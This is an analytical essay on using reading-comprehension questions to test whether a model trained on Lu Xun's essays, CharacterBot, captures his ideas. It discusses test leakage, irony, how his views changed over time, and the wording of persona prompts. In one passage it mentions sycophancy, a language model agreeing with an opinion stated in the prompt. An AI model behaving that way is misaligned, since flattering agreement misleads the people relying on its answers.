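# Whether Reading-Comprehension Questions Can Measure a Language Model's Alignment with a Named Author's Ideas

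## What such a test is meant to show

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to follow the words so far. Several research groups have trained or instructed such models to speak as a particular author, then tried to measure how closely the models' output matches the author's ideas. One method is a reading-comprehension test like those used in schools. Researchers write questions about a passage by the author and check whether the model gives the answers the passage supports.

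The fullest example comes from *Beyond Profile* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tests CharacterBot, a model trained on 638 essays by the Chinese writer Lu Xun. One question addresses the model as Lu Xun, who died in 1936, and asks why "you" think literature in China has not changed or progressed much. Of the four answers offered, the correct one is the lack of revolution and progress as a backdrop, because Lu Xun had written in an essay on the new literature of his day that stagnant writing reflected the absence of any real revolution. CharacterBot chose this answer. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, chose the influence of old-school figures, which sounds reasonable but is not what the essay argues. It is still hard to say exactly what CharacterBot got right.

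Lu Xun was the pen name of Zhou Shuren, born in 1881, who left medical school in Japan for literature and made his name in 1918 with the story "Diary of a Madman". *Lu Xun's Ideas on “Hard Translation”*, by Pérez-Barreiro Nolla, reports wide agreement that he is the most important modern Chinese writer. From late 1927 he wrote mainly political and polemical essays, which make him a convenient subject. An essayist says what he thinks in his own voice and gives reasons, often against a named opponent, so a question writer can point to the sentence that settles the answer. With a novelist, the question writer must first work out which opinions belong to the author and which to the characters. Wang and colleagues left fiction aside for roughly this reason. But Lu Xun was a master of irony, so the literal meaning of a sentence is not always his position, and his politics moved towards Marxism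 in the late 1920s, so what he thought may depend on the year.

### The exam and the missing passage

A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives a model to work from. A prompt such as "You are Lu Xun, answer in his voice" sets up a persona, the character the model speaks as. A few sample answers can also do this. Fine-tuning goes further by changing the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and train it more on a small, chosen set. CharacterBot is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained further on Lu Xun's essays and on exercises that another model generated from them.

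When the model answers by picking a letter, the tester only has to compare it with the correct option in the answer key. Free answers have to be read, and there may be hundreds of them, so researchers often use a judge model, a second language model that grades answers according to marking instructions. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, to mark content and style separately, and had two human graders with literary training score some of the systems as well. Such marks may be unreliable. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, notes that neither human judges nor current models are trained to judge whether prose fits its period, and it uses separate models built for that purpose.

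In a school reading-comprehension test, pupils get a passage and answer questions about it, such as what the writer claims and on what grounds. The examiner takes the correct answers from the passage and adds wrong ones that might tempt a careless reader. In a well-made test, pupils can find the answers by reading attentively, but not without reading the passage. Wang and colleagues took their multiple-choice format from these exams and called it an effective way to assess whether the bot "truly understands the author's ideas".

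The pupil, however, has the passage in view, and the model does not. The difference is visible in the notation that Wang and colleagues use for the task:

$$A^* = \arg\max_{A_i} M(Q, \{A_1, \ldots, A_n\}; \theta)$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the options, $\theta$ represents the model's parameters, and $A^*$ is the option to which the model $M$ gives the highest value. For open questions the formula is $A = M(Q; \theta)$. Neither formula includes the essay, so the model must draw on the wording of the question and options or on its parameters. Those parameters reflect the essays in the later training, anything by or about Lu Xun in the original training, and a great deal of common sense about literature and politics.

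Here, a "comprehension probe" means a question written from a passage by the named figure (the real author whose ideas the model is supposed to reproduce) and put to the model without the passage. Most teachers would not consider this a reading-comprehension test, because a pupil without the passage would have to remember it, know the author well enough to reconstruct his view, or guess.

### Three things a good score could mean

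If the model still does well, the natural conclusion is that it is ideologically aligned with the author, meaning that its answers agree with the positions and reasons the author set out. But people who say this may mean quite different things.

People who say a model is aligned with the ideas of an author such as Lu Xun may mean that it knows what the author argued, as a scholar would. They may mean that it can answer as the author would. This takes more than knowledge, since the model has to reason from the author's point of view, but a well-prepared actor could do it while disagreeing with every line. Or they may mean that the model holds the author's views itself, and would rely on them in its own judgments without being asked to answer as Lu Xun.

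Work on other subjects also distinguishes knowing an author's ideas from answering as the author would. *MirrorMind* (2025), a system for simulating individual scientists, separates "PaperQA", which retrieves and cites what a scientist wrote, from "AuthorQA", where the answer must be factually right and fit the scientist's reasoning style, conceptual preferences and "taste". Under this distinction, a model could pass PaperQA and fail AuthorQA. Neither task requires the system to believe the scientist's theories.

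A single answer can fit all three meanings. One sample question from the CharacterBot data asks "you" who bears responsibility for the poor quality of translations. In the reference answer, the translators are at fault, but so are the literary world, the publishers, and especially the critics, who ought to point out bad work and reward good work. A model that gives this answer may be reporting Lu Xun's argument without attributing it to him. It may be playing Lu Xun, and would defend publishers just as fluently if the prompt gave it a publisher's part. Or it may have come to hold this view of critics itself, so that it would give the same advice to a translator who had never mentioned Lu Xun.

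A tester needs more than one answer to tell these apart. She can ask in the third person what Lu Xun argued, which tests the model's knowledge without asking it to play him. She can also raise an objection that he answered elsewhere in his essays and see whether the reply follows his reasoning. To test for belief, she would have to look at what the model says and does when it is no longer playing the persona, and perhaps at its internal workings.

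The answer may also show none of the three. The view that critics share the blame for bad translations is sensible, and an editor might offer it without having read Lu Xun. His more distinctive position on translation was a defence of literalism, which Pérez-Barreiro Nolla explains by Lu Xun's historical situation. A question about that defence would be harder to answer from good sense alone.

### Validity and reliability

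Test designers ask whether a test is valid and reliable. A test is valid if its score measures what its users say it measures. It is reliable if the score stays the same when the same model takes the test again, when another competent grader marks it, or when the questions are reworded without changing their meaning.

A test can easily be reliable without measuring what it is meant to measure. When the human graders scored answers from CharacterBot and its rivals, their agreement came to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. This is respectable evidence of reliability, but agreement could be just as high if a convincing imitation of Lu Xun's prose had swayed both graders. A valid test does have to be reliable, because a score that varies widely when someone rewords the questions cannot be a good measure of the author's arguments,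 which stay the same.

Validity also applies more to a claim about a score than to the score itself. The same correct answers could be decent evidence that a model knows Lu Xun's positions, weaker evidence that it can reason as he did, and almost no evidence that it shares his opinions. So it makes little sense to ask whether comprehension probes are valid without first choosing one of these three meanings of alignment.

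When an author is alive, testers can check a model's answers with the author as well as against the texts. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then put the same ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the model, collecting four answers to each from the model. One of the researchers, Strasser, explains in Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* that Dennett appealed to them partly because, unlike Kant, he could say what he thought of the results. Their main question, though, was whether people would find the model's texts hard to distinguish from a philosopher's, and a text can be hard to distinguish from Dennett's while arguing something he would reject. Dennett could have objected to such a text, but Lu Xun is dead,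 so for CharacterBot his essays have to serve as both the training material and the standard of correctness.

### How researchers came to test for arguments

Early work in this line had no questions at all. Beg, Zafar and Anjum (2022), in *Cloning Ideology and Style Using Deep Learning*, set out to generate text on new topics with a given author's ideology and style. They trained a neural network to predict the next character, letter by letter, on one author's writings and on general text from which a second model had removed passages that contradicted the author. They then measured perplexity, which for a text $S$ of $n$ units is

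$$PP(S) = P(w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_n)^{-1/n}$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the whole sequence. Lower is better. Their model scored around 3 on unseen text, about the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely characters at each step. In most of their experiments perplexity was lower on new text by the same author than on text by somebody else, and they concluded that the model had captured the author's style and ideology.

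That is a big conclusion to draw from predicting letters. An author's favourite words and usual subjects would also lower the perplexity, whatever he argued, and Beg and colleagues say that the model cannot handle words by their meaning. Six or seven per cent of the words it produced were not in the dictionary. Beg and colleagues also did not judge the networks by perplexity alone. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reached a perplexity of 1.67, yet they judged their own network better at ideology and style because the transformer predicted whole words.

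The role-play models of the next few years were much more fluent, but their makers mostly had a different aim. According to Wang and colleagues' survey of this work, some developers fine-tuned models to memorise a character's profile, such as birth date and occupation, while others used dialogue from novels and screenplays or put the profile into the prompt. Such a model can get every date in Lu Xun's life right and still be unable to explain what his quarrels were about.

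In 2025 several groups turned to opinions. Wang and colleagues argued that a simulation should cover a person's worldview and foundational beliefs, and that a writer's works were the place to find them. Zeng, Chen and colleagues made a similar complaint in *PersLLM* (November 2025), that existing personified models "fail to capture personified knowledge or express persistent opinion". A reading exam looks attractive for this purpose because perplexity and profile facts show very little about how well a model captures an author's argument.

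Wang and colleagues also changed what they claimed for CharacterBot. In the preprint's abstract, the model was to replicate a character's "distinctive thought processes". In the version published with the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025, this became "distinctive thought patterns as manifested in the textual works of a character". Under the later wording, the model replicates patterns that a reader can check in the texts, rather than processes in the author's head. Wang and colleagues also list cognitive reasoning and long-term consistency in beliefs among the things their three tasks leave unexplored, so the tasks can hardly support a claim of genuine comprehension.

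The stronger language remains, however. The published abstract still describes the training as aligning the model with Lu Xun's "internal ideation", and the paper credits CharacterBot with gains in "ideological depth". A reader could take away either the modest claim or the ambitious one from the same scores.

Which one is right matters for the uses Wang and colleagues propose. They recommend CharacterBot for literary study and creative exploration, would limit it to educational and creative settings, and warn that such simulations must not misrepresent the author's ideas. The worry is concrete for Lu Xun, whom Mao Zedong praised in 1940 as a great thinker and a great revolutionary. The Communist Party made that its orthodox assessment, although Lu Xun had kept his distance from political organisations, including the Party. Changes to his place in Chinese school textbooks still attract public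 attention. A pupil who asks a simulated Lu Xun about revolution gets a first-person reply in prose like his, usually without a reference to any essay. If the model has learned his style but only some of his arguments, the pupil will find that hard to notice.

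## How an author's essays become test questions

Wang and colleagues took the 638 essays from Wikisource, a free online library. The essays come from 17 collections, which range from seven to 66 essays each. More than half of the essays (351) come from the eight collections that Lu Xun wrote from 1930 onwards, in the last seven years of his life.

GPT-4o then received each essay with its title and wrote three multiple-choice questions about it. In response to a separate prompt, it wrote three open questions with reference answers, giving 1,914 questions of each kind. The dataset also has 1,907 style exercises, in which the model turns a passage of plain modern Chinese back into Lu Xun's style. After people had checked the questions, Wang and colleagues split them at random, with 85 per cent for training, 5 per cent for monitoring the training and 10 per cent for the test.

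GPT-4o must write three questions about each essay, regardless of what the essay contains. According to ChinaFile's *The True Story of Lu Xun*, Lu Xun's essays include introductions to his story collections, attacks on people he felt had slighted him, and elegies for students who died in demonstrations. A long polemic may contain a dozen arguments worth asking about, but an elegy may contain only one, in which case GPT-4o has to ask about it three times or treat a passing remark as an opinion.

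### The instructions to GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o several rules for writing questions. Every question had to address Lu Xun as "you" and ask for his view, without using "Lu Xun", "the author", "this article" or "the text". It also had to explain any special concept it involved. A multiple-choice question needed four options, one of them correct. The grounding rule, which required everything to come from the essay alone, does the most to make the test resemble a reading exam.

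One of the resulting questions is whether critics and creators should take on the same role. According to the answer key, they should not, because criticism and creation require different skills. The essay's title, its date and whoever Lu Xun was arguing with are missing.

For the open questions, GPT-4o also had to write the reference answers in Lu Xun's style and from his perspective. A model trained on these imitations therefore learns Lu Xun's opinions partly in GPT-4o's words.

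### What CharacterBot studied before the test

CharacterBot's training began with next-word prediction on Lu Xun's essays. An essayist who writes "I" seldom gives his own name, so a model may learn the opinions without connecting them to Lu Xun. Wang and colleagues therefore used a method they call Authorial Perspective Reframing, in which a language model paraphrased each essay in the third person, sentence by sentence, using phrases such as "Lu Xun pointed out" and "Lu Xun mocked" and repeating his name as often as possible. Training went through both the essays and the paraphrases three times, so each argument appeared roughly six times before training on questions began.

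Fine-tuning then made three more passes over the training share of the questions and style exercises. These came from the same prompts as the test questions, in the same format and about the same body of essays.

Wang and colleagues did not retrain all of the model's parameters. They adapted LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that leaves the original parameters as they are and trains a small addition to them. In their version, CharLoRA, a layer of the network computes

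$$h = W_0x + B_iAx$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that enters the layer and $h$ is the list that leaves it. $W_0$ is a large table of original parameters, which stays fixed. $A$ reduces $x$ to 64 numbers, and $B_i$ expands them back to full length. If $W_0$ has 3,500 rows and 3,500 columns, it holds about 12 million numbers, while $A$ and $B_i$ together hold about 450,000, so training takes much less computation. All the tasks share $A$, and each task $i$ has its own $B_i$. Wang and colleagues describe the design as a general expert on Lu Xun's language working with experts on particular tasks.

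Wang and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by changing or removing some and retraining the model. Replacing CharLoRA with ordinary LoRA worsened results on every measure. A variant with multiple LoRA modules did slightly better than ordinary LoRA but worse than CharLoRA. Removing the third-person paraphrases lowered the style score for open answers from 2.885 to 2.536 out of 5, and the score for matching Lu Xun's style in the rewriting exercises from 0.937 to 0.895. The lower style scores are a little surprising, because the paraphrases are in modern Chinese and ought to help mainly with the arguments. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the paraphrases help the model separate the narrative perspective from the content.

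It would have been more informative to also test a model trained on the essays and paraphrases but not on GPT-4o's practice questions. Comparing its score with CharacterBot's would show how much of CharacterBot's score comes from knowing Lu Xun's work and how much from familiarity with this kind of exam. The comparisons that Wang and colleagues discuss vary the architecture and the paraphrases, so they cannot separate these two effects. CharacterBot's rivals had no such practice, so its lead over them on the multiple-choice test may also come partly from familiarity with the exam.

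### Questions with siblings

A random split can mean that the researchers drew individual questions or that they drew whole essays. Suppose they drew questions. Each multiple-choice question has two siblings, the other two that GPT-4o wrote about the same essay. The chance that a given sibling falls outside the training set is 0.15, and the chance that both do is 0.15 squared. The chance that at least one sibling is in the training set is therefore

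$$1 - 0.15^2 = 0.9775$$

or about 98 per cent. The test has about 191 multiple-choice questions, and only four or so would come from an essay on which CharacterBot had not practised a question of the same kind. If the open questions count as well, each test question has five siblings, and the chance that none of them is in the training set is less than one in ten thousand. They probably should count, because the tasks share the matrix $A$, and what the model learns from an open question can affect how it answers a multiple-choice one.

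If Wang and colleagues drew whole essays instead, about 64 essays would go to the test set with all their questions, and no test question would share an essay with a training question. They describe the split as random, which fits both procedures. Either the code that assigns the questions or a count of the test questions whose essay also appears in the training set would show which procedure they used.

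How much practising on one question helps a model answer another from the same essay depends on the essay. If GPT-4o had followed its question about who is to blame for bad translations with one about what critics should do, a model that had practised on the second would already have learned half the answer to the first. Such overlap is hard to avoid when an essay is short and makes a single argument.

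Splitting by essay would not remove the overlap entirely, because all 638 essays are in the text CharacterBot was first trained on. The overlap can be acceptable in a tool for literary study, which should be trained on as many of the essays as possible. It becomes a problem when someone takes the score as evidence that the model has learned Lu Xun's "thought patterns", since a model that had learned them should also be able to answer questions about texts it was not trained on. Researchers could test for that by keeping some essays out of every stage of training.

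| What the researchers hold out | What the model may still have studied | What a correct answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | The essay and other questions about it | It has learned what this essay contains |
| All questions about an essay | The essay itself | It can answer questions on a text it has read but not practised |
| An essay and its questions | Other essays on the same dispute | It can carry Lu Xun's position over to a related text |
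| A whole collection | Essays from other years | It can work out his side in a quarrel it has not met |
| A whole period | Everything from before or after | It can anticipate or reconstruct a change in his views |

Holding out a period would be a severe test, and failing it would not always count against the model. A well-informed reader in 1927 might not have predicted what Lu Xun would write in 1933. His targets also changed. According to Gale's *Lu Xun (1881-1936)*, he attacked the warlord government in Beijing in the 1920s and the Nationalists in the 1930s. Holding out a collection seems better for most purposes, because it removes many of the neighbouring essays in which he continued the same argument.

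Removing an essay from the later training does not make it unseen, because this writer is so famous that Qwen was very probably already trained on it. Researchers would have to test the original Qwen on the same held-out questions and measure how much CharacterBot improves on it.

Role-play research already uses this idea to some extent. RoleBench, an earlier test with 100 characters, has one part with held-out instructions and another with held-out characters. *RoleMRC* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results for its own role-playing models on each part separately.

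### Sentences Lu Xun wrote but did not mean

Even with a clean split, the answer key could be wrong, because essays contain many sentences that their author does not believe. Lu Xun often quotes other people, sometimes to make fun of them. His *南腔北調集* (Project Gutenberg edition, 2008), one of the 17 collections, opens with a newspaper telegram about the foreign minister's close friendship with a Japanese diplomat. To write a question about what "you" think, GPT-4o first has to identify whose words these are.

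One example Wang and colleagues chose to show CharacterBot's strengths depends on a passage of this kind. In his essay "Head", Lu Xun answered the critic Liang Shiqiu, who had attacked the morals of a man called Lu Sao because Lu Sao had become the model for romantic writers in general. Lu Xun remarked that Lu Sao was now being punished for the crime of influence and not for any crime of his own, and added "how lamentable!" GPT-4o's question was why "you" mention this. CharacterBot replied that Lu Sao was not an evil person and was punished because his ideas influenced others. Tongyi Xingchen, a role-play system from Alibaba, replied that it had never mentioned Lu Sao and asked whether the user meant Rousseau.

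Tongyi Xingchen guessed correctly that Lu Sao is Rousseau, though Wang and colleagues call the connection erroneous and count the reply as an error. The characters 卢骚 are an older Chinese rendering of Rousseau's name, now usually written 卢梭. Tongyi Xingchen still deserved to lose marks for not answering the question. GPT-4o had ignored the instruction to explain unfamiliar terms. CharacterBot's answer mostly restates the question and gives no indication of who Lu Sao was or that Lu Xun was ridiculing Liang's reasoning.

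Another of their examples asks why "you" think the most effective critics of classical texts are people who have read them. Lu Xun concedes in "Ancient Texts and Vernacular Chinese" that they are, because they know the texts' faults firsthand. But he is arguing against people who wanted the young to study the classics before writing in the modern language. He then jokes that nobody would tell a student to smoke several hundred ounces of opium before writing against the drug. GPT-4o's question includes only the concession, so a model could answer it correctly and still be wrong about which side Lu Xun was on.

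Irony causes similar trouble. In 1927 Lu Xun warned young writers that passing off strong feelings as a mere sigh of regret would not protect them, then told readers to take his own essay as only such a sigh. A question writer who took that line literally would record the opposite of what he meant. The stock phrase for the sigh, *ketan ye fu* ("how lamentable"), also closes the passage about Rousseau.

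Much of the dataset comes from years when Lu Xun had good reason to be indirect. In 1933 and 1934, when the Nationalist government's censorship was at its worst, he published under more than 70 pen names. *Politics of Time as Poetics of Being* argues for separating his specific political positions from the politics of his writing, which readers have to reconstruct from its style. If that is right, even an accurate, plain statement of an essay's content will miss some of its politics.

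The paraphrases in CharacterBot's training have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues told the paraphrasing model to add no interpretation, but also offered it "Lu Xun believed" and "Lu Xun mocked" as alternatives. Choosing between those verbs is an interpretation, and often the most important one in the paragraph.

### Answers that depend on the year

Lu Xun also changed his mind. In an influential 1933 account, the Communist critic Qu Qiubai described him as having moved from the theory of evolution to the theory of class. Nakai 中井 starts from this account in *魯迅の「進化論から階級論へ」についての覚え書（上）* and divides Lu Xun's work into three periods: 1903 to 1917, 1918 to 1927 and 1928 to 1936.

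Lu Xun gave his own account in the preface to *Three Leisures*, another of the 17 collections. He wrote that he had long believed the young would surpass the old, until he saw young people in Guangdong in 1927 split into two camps and inform on one another. The correct answer to "Do you think the young are better than the old?" therefore depends on the year. The question writer's rules remove the title and any mention of the essay, so it is hard to tell which period's views the answer should reflect. Two essays could produce nearly the same question with opposite correct answers, and even a model that could perfectly describe how his views changed would have no way to get both right.

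Some changes in an author's views are harder to see in a short answer. The second part of Nakai's (中井) paper, *魯迅の「進化論から階級論へ」についての覚え書（下）*, draws on Zhou Zhan'an's argument that Lu Xun continued to accept evolution as natural science after 1928, while his main interest shifted to Marxist social thought. Lu Xun could have answered yes to "Do you believe in evolution?" in both 1919 and 1935 but meant something different each time.

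Specialists also disagree about some of this. The critic Tang Tao 唐 (2024), in *一個應該大寫的文學主體*, recalls an outline he wrote around the end of 1938, in which Lu Xun reached the theory of class revolution through evolution, Nietzsche's superman and the ancient writer Ji Kang's anger at the world. Other critics attacked Tang for giving Nietzsche too large a place in Lu Xun's early thought, and he stayed silent about it for decades. When GPT-4o writes an answer key on a subject like this, one reading becomes the correct option and the others may well become distractors.

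### The grounding rule and what it costs

The keys would probably be worse without the grounding rule. GPT-4o has learned from a great deal of writing about Lu Xun as well as from his essays, and some of that writing had a political purpose. According to MCLC's *Lu Xun review essay*, the Communist Party began to build him into its story of national revival as soon as he died. A question writer allowed to use outside knowledge could easily base a key on his reputation. With the rule, a reader who doubts a key can check the essay for the sentence that supports it. The rule also keeps opinions from 1935 out of the keys for a 1925 essay.

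There is some evidence that the rule works. GPT-4o had access to the essays when it wrote the multiple-choice questions, and when it later took the test without them, it got about a quarter of the answers wrong. At least some of the answers marked correct must therefore depend on what the essays say, or on how GPT-4o read them.

The drawback is that readers often need information from outside the essay. Knowing Liang's article helps a reader understand the remark about Rousseau, and recognising a disguised protest may require knowing what the censors were doing that month. The rule excludes such knowledge. It also excludes questions that compare essays, such as how and why Lu Xun's view of the young changed. Such comparisons would be among the best tests of whether a model has grasped his thought.

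A better rule would require the answer to come from Lu Xun's writings but let the question writer use dates, the texts Lu Xun was replying to and the notes in scholarly editions. For each question, a specialist could record the year, who is speaking in the passage and whether the tone is ironic. A second specialist could then answer from the essay without seeing the answer key, and the researchers could drop any question on which the two disagreed. This would be slow for all 1,914 questions, but it seems feasible for the 191 or so in the test.

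### A test with the passage in view

GPT-4o had to supply an answer to every question it wrote, so the test has no questions where the correct reply is that Lu Xun's text does not settle the matter. RoleMRC includes such questions, and it gives the model the passage.

Lu and colleagues built their dataset around roughly 10,200 invented characters. GPT-4o expanded a one-sentence description of each into a profile with skills, a manner of speaking and limits to what the character knows. For each profile, the researchers then searched a large collection of reading-comprehension questions, and treated the most related question as within the character's knowledge and the least related as beyond it. For example, Evan Brightcode is a web developer, so a question about what a full-stack developer does is within his knowledge, but one about foods that raise the platelet count is not.

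The right response depends on both the passage and the character. If the passage contains the answer and the subject suits the character, the model should answer in the character's voice. If the passage does not contain the answer, the model should say it cannot answer from the passage. If the passage contains the answer but the subject is beyond the character, the model should decline. In some items, it should instead admit the limitation and try anyway.

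Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on their data, which improved its ability to speak in character about twice as much as its ability to answer or decline correctly. The judge model, GPT-4-turbo, found the replies of Lu's model in character 97 per cent of the time, compared with 84.5 per cent for Meta's own instruction-trained version of the same model. Lu's model scored 74.67 per cent on answering or declining correctly, compared with 68.17 per cent for Meta's version.

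With little extra work, Wang and colleagues could check whether each essay supports the answer key by giving a strong model the essay along with the question. A question that the model misses even with the essay may well have a bad key, while one that it misses only without the essay probably depends on Lu Xun's text.

Questions that the model should decline to answer would be harder to adapt to Lu Xun. Evan Brightcode exists only in his profile, so Lu and colleagues could decide what he knows, and even then they relied on a rough measure of text similarity. Lu Xun read and wrote about a very wide range of subjects, so somebody would have to search all 638 essays, and probably his letters too, before marking a question as one he did not address.

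## Asking the model as "you", and asking again in other words

The rules of the CharacterBot test require every question to address the model as "you" and leave out Lu Xun's name. This wording suits a conversation with a simulated author, but the question then doesn't identify whose opinion the tester wants.

A chat model normally takes "you" to mean the assistant, the helpful character that its developers trained it to play. After a prompt such as "You are Lu Xun", "you" can mean the persona instead. The model may also treat the question as a factual one about Lu Xun, recall what he wrote, and put that into the first person. The answer alone seldom shows which reading the model took.

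Sometimes it is easy to tell that the assistant is speaking. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked ten models for "your opinion" on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire, without requiring them to pick one of its options. The models picked none in many replies. The researchers read 100 of these, and in 95 the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, typically because it was an AI. Tongyi Xingchen's reply to the question about Rousseau, "I have never mentioned 'Lu Sao'", is harder to classify because it is false if Lu Xun is speaking but true if the assistant is.

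### Whose opinion about critics?

The question "Do you think critics and creators should take on the same role?" shows how much this matters. Options A and C both mean no, A because the two jobs need different skills, and C because creative work can make a critic less fair. The answer key is A. Options B and D both mean yes, B because criticism and creation improve each other, and D provided that the critic has enough creative talent.

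Suppose no prompt has set a persona, so the model answers for itself. It may well pick A, since many people think reviewing novels and writing them are different skills. The tester then records a correct answer, even though the model didn't use Lu Xun's ideas to reach it. The model may just as easily pick B, and the tester records a mistake about Lu Xun, although the model was not answering about him.

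If a model's default opinion happens to match the answer key, repeating the question would not expose the coincidence. Models often have firm default opinions, and one whose opinion matches the key will be right nearly every time. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, asked nine models neutrally worded questions on disputed issues. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, the model took the same side at least 95 per cent of the time before it had seen any arguments.

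A tester can find these coincidences by putting each question to the same model with the persona and without it. If $b$ questions come out right only with the persona, $c$ only without it, and there are $n$ questions in all, then

$$\text{accuracy with persona} - \text{accuracy without persona} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

In an invented result for the 191 or so test questions, the model gets 130 right both as Lu Xun and as itself, 20 only as Lu Xun, 8 only as itself, and 33 neither way. It scores 150 (79 per cent) as Lu Xun and 138 as itself, so the persona adds only 12 correct answers, or about 6 percentage points. The 130 questions it gets right both ways are poor evidence that it adopted the persona. They may still reflect knowledge of Lu Xun's work, since a model might recognise an essay from an unusual phrase and answer from memory without any persona.

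### The missing role prompt

Wang and colleagues print their instructions for writing questions, paraphrasing essays and marking answers, but they don't print any prompt telling the models they compare with CharacterBot to be Lu Xun. They link to a public code repository, which would show whether there was such a prompt if it includes the scripts that ran those models.

The paper contains mixed evidence on whether the models were told to answer as Lu Xun. The marking instructions describe the systems as chatbots "simulating Lu Xun's responses", and the style exercises ask for a passage in "your tone", which makes little sense for a model with no role. The original Qwen also scored 2.818 out of 5 for style, close to CharacterBot's 2.885, although the judge model was told to deduct marks for modern vernacular Chinese, which an assistant with no role would usually write. These details suggest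 that Qwen was given a role. However, Tongyi Xingchen's reply would be odd from a system that had just been told to be Lu Xun, who wrote about Lu Sao.

Whether the rival models had a role prompt matters because CharacterBot did not need one. It was trained on more than 3,000 questions in which "you" was always Lu Xun. If its rivals had no prompt, they were answering as themselves rather than as Lu Xun. The original Qwen's multiple-choice score of 78.7 per cent would then be remarkable, because an ordinary assistant's own answers would have matched nearly four in five answer keys. CharacterBot scored 88.0 per cent, but some of that 9-point lead might disappear if Qwen were told "You are Lu Xun". If the rivals did have a role prompt, the comparison is fairer.

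*Stick to your Role!* (2024), a study of how steadily models express values while playing figures such as Abraham Lincoln and Nelson Mandela, gives the wording used to assign the role to each type of model. For models that accept a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, the wording is "You are" followed by the name.

### Questions that state the view

Even with the right persona, a question can supply much of its own answer. The question about classical texts, which asks why "you" think their most effective critic is someone who has read them, already contains Lu Xun's thesis, so the model only has to give the reason. Linguists call such a built-in assumption a presupposition, and anyone who begins a reply with "because" has accepted it.

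The overlap is even closer in Chinese. Lu Xun begins his sentence by conceding that people disparage old books most forcefully when they have read them, and GPT-4o's question reuses his words for "disparage", "most forceful" and "read old books". This leaves only his next clause to test, that such a reader knows the books' faults and can turn their own weapons against them.

CharacterBot replied that people who have read the classics can often spot their flaws, and so are more likely to criticise and reject them. This answer is only partly successful, though Wang and colleagues present it as a success. It explained why these readers are more *likely* to be critics, when the question was why they are the most *effective* ones. It also left out the idea of using the texts against themselves. The baseline model, Llama 3.1, answered that such readers once revered the classics and lost their passion,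 which is plainly not Lu Xun's reason. The question did not require either model to decide whether the thesis was Lu Xun's.

Of the five questions that Wang and colleagues print in full, three ask why "you" hold or mention a view that the question itself states. The question about translation assumes that the quality is poor. Only the question about critics and creators leaves the position open. Five chosen examples cannot show how many of the 3,828 questions state or assume a view, but anyone with the dataset could count them.

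Rewriting the question separates the position from the reason.

| Wording | What a good answer would suggest | What a bad answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| **Original:** Why do you think people who have read the classics are their most effective critics? | The model can find the reason once it has the thesis | It has missed the reason, even with the thesis in front of it |
| **Neutral:** Does having read the classics make someone a more effective critic of them, a less effective one, or neither? Why? | It can reach the position and the reason unaided, from Lu Xun or from good sense | If it did well on the original, it needed the thesis |
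| **Third person:** What did Lu Xun hold about who criticises the classics most effectively, and why? | It knows his argument and connects it with his name | If it did well as "you", the view may be its own, or it has not linked the view to him |
| **Reversed:** Why do you think people who have never read the classics are their most effective critics? | If it rejects the premise and gives his reason, it did not depend on a helpful question | If it defends the premise, it may have been going along with the original too |

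The neutral version can follow the method of Triedman and Shmatikov, who had a language model rephrase possibly loaded questions into six neutral templates, so that a change in the answer would come from the arguments they supplied and not from the phrasing. They were concerned about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with an opinion in the prompt. Their templates force a choice between two sides, but an essayist's position is often "neither" or "it depends", so a test on Lu Xun should allow those answers.

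The third-person version is most useful when its results differ from the original's. If the untrained Qwen can explain what Lu Xun held but fails when the question is about "you", it had the information but did not use it. Wang and colleagues' test would count this as a failure to understand Lu Xun. CharacterBot should do well in the third person, since the paraphrases in its training attached his name to almost every argument. If it does badly there but well as "you", the paraphrases did not work as intended.

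Reversing the thesis is the hardest test, partly because the false version sounds somewhat like him. A model that has learned only that he was hostile to the classics could easily defend critics who have never read them. CharacterBot may be especially vulnerable because most premises in its practice questions were presumably true, so it had little training in rejecting false ones. A fair test would mix true and false premises. Otherwise, a model that objected to every premise would score perfectly. Challenging the model's answer is a separate test, which measures how firmly it keeps to a view.

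### "You are", "think of" and the interview

A tester can word a persona prompt in several ways. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 earlier papers. Thirty gave the model a role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), while 14 described someone in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") and asked how she would answer. Four used an interview format, in which the prompt includes a few questions about the person's identity, already answered in the first person, and the model continues as the interviewee.

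Lutz and colleagues compared these formats on five open models. In one task, the models answered 100 opinion-survey questions as members of eight demographic groups. The researchers measured the distance between the models' answers and those of real Americans, on a scale where zero means the two distributions match and random answers score 0.25. For the best model, OLMo-2-7B, "You are" and "Think of" both averaged 0.14 when the prompt described the group explicitly, and the interview averaged 0.12. When only a surname and title indicated the group, all three averaged 0.14. So changing from second to third person made almost no difference on average, and the interview helped a little.

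The interview generally led to more replies in which the model refused or described itself as an AI, a drawback that matters more for a simulated author. Gemma-3-27B did this every time for some combinations of prompt and group, while the rate for three of the other models never exceeded 2.4 per cent. Lutz and colleagues suspect that the persona conflicted with the instruction to behave as an assistant. They had put the persona in the user's message and expect that putting it in a system prompt would reduce the problem.

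An interview with Lu Xun could begin with his name, his birthplace and the year, then move to the test question. Stating the year would also help with views that he changed over time. But the evidence comes from demographic groups. Their members disagree with one another, and a model scores higher for reproducing that disagreement, whereas Lu Xun usually takes a single position in a given essay.

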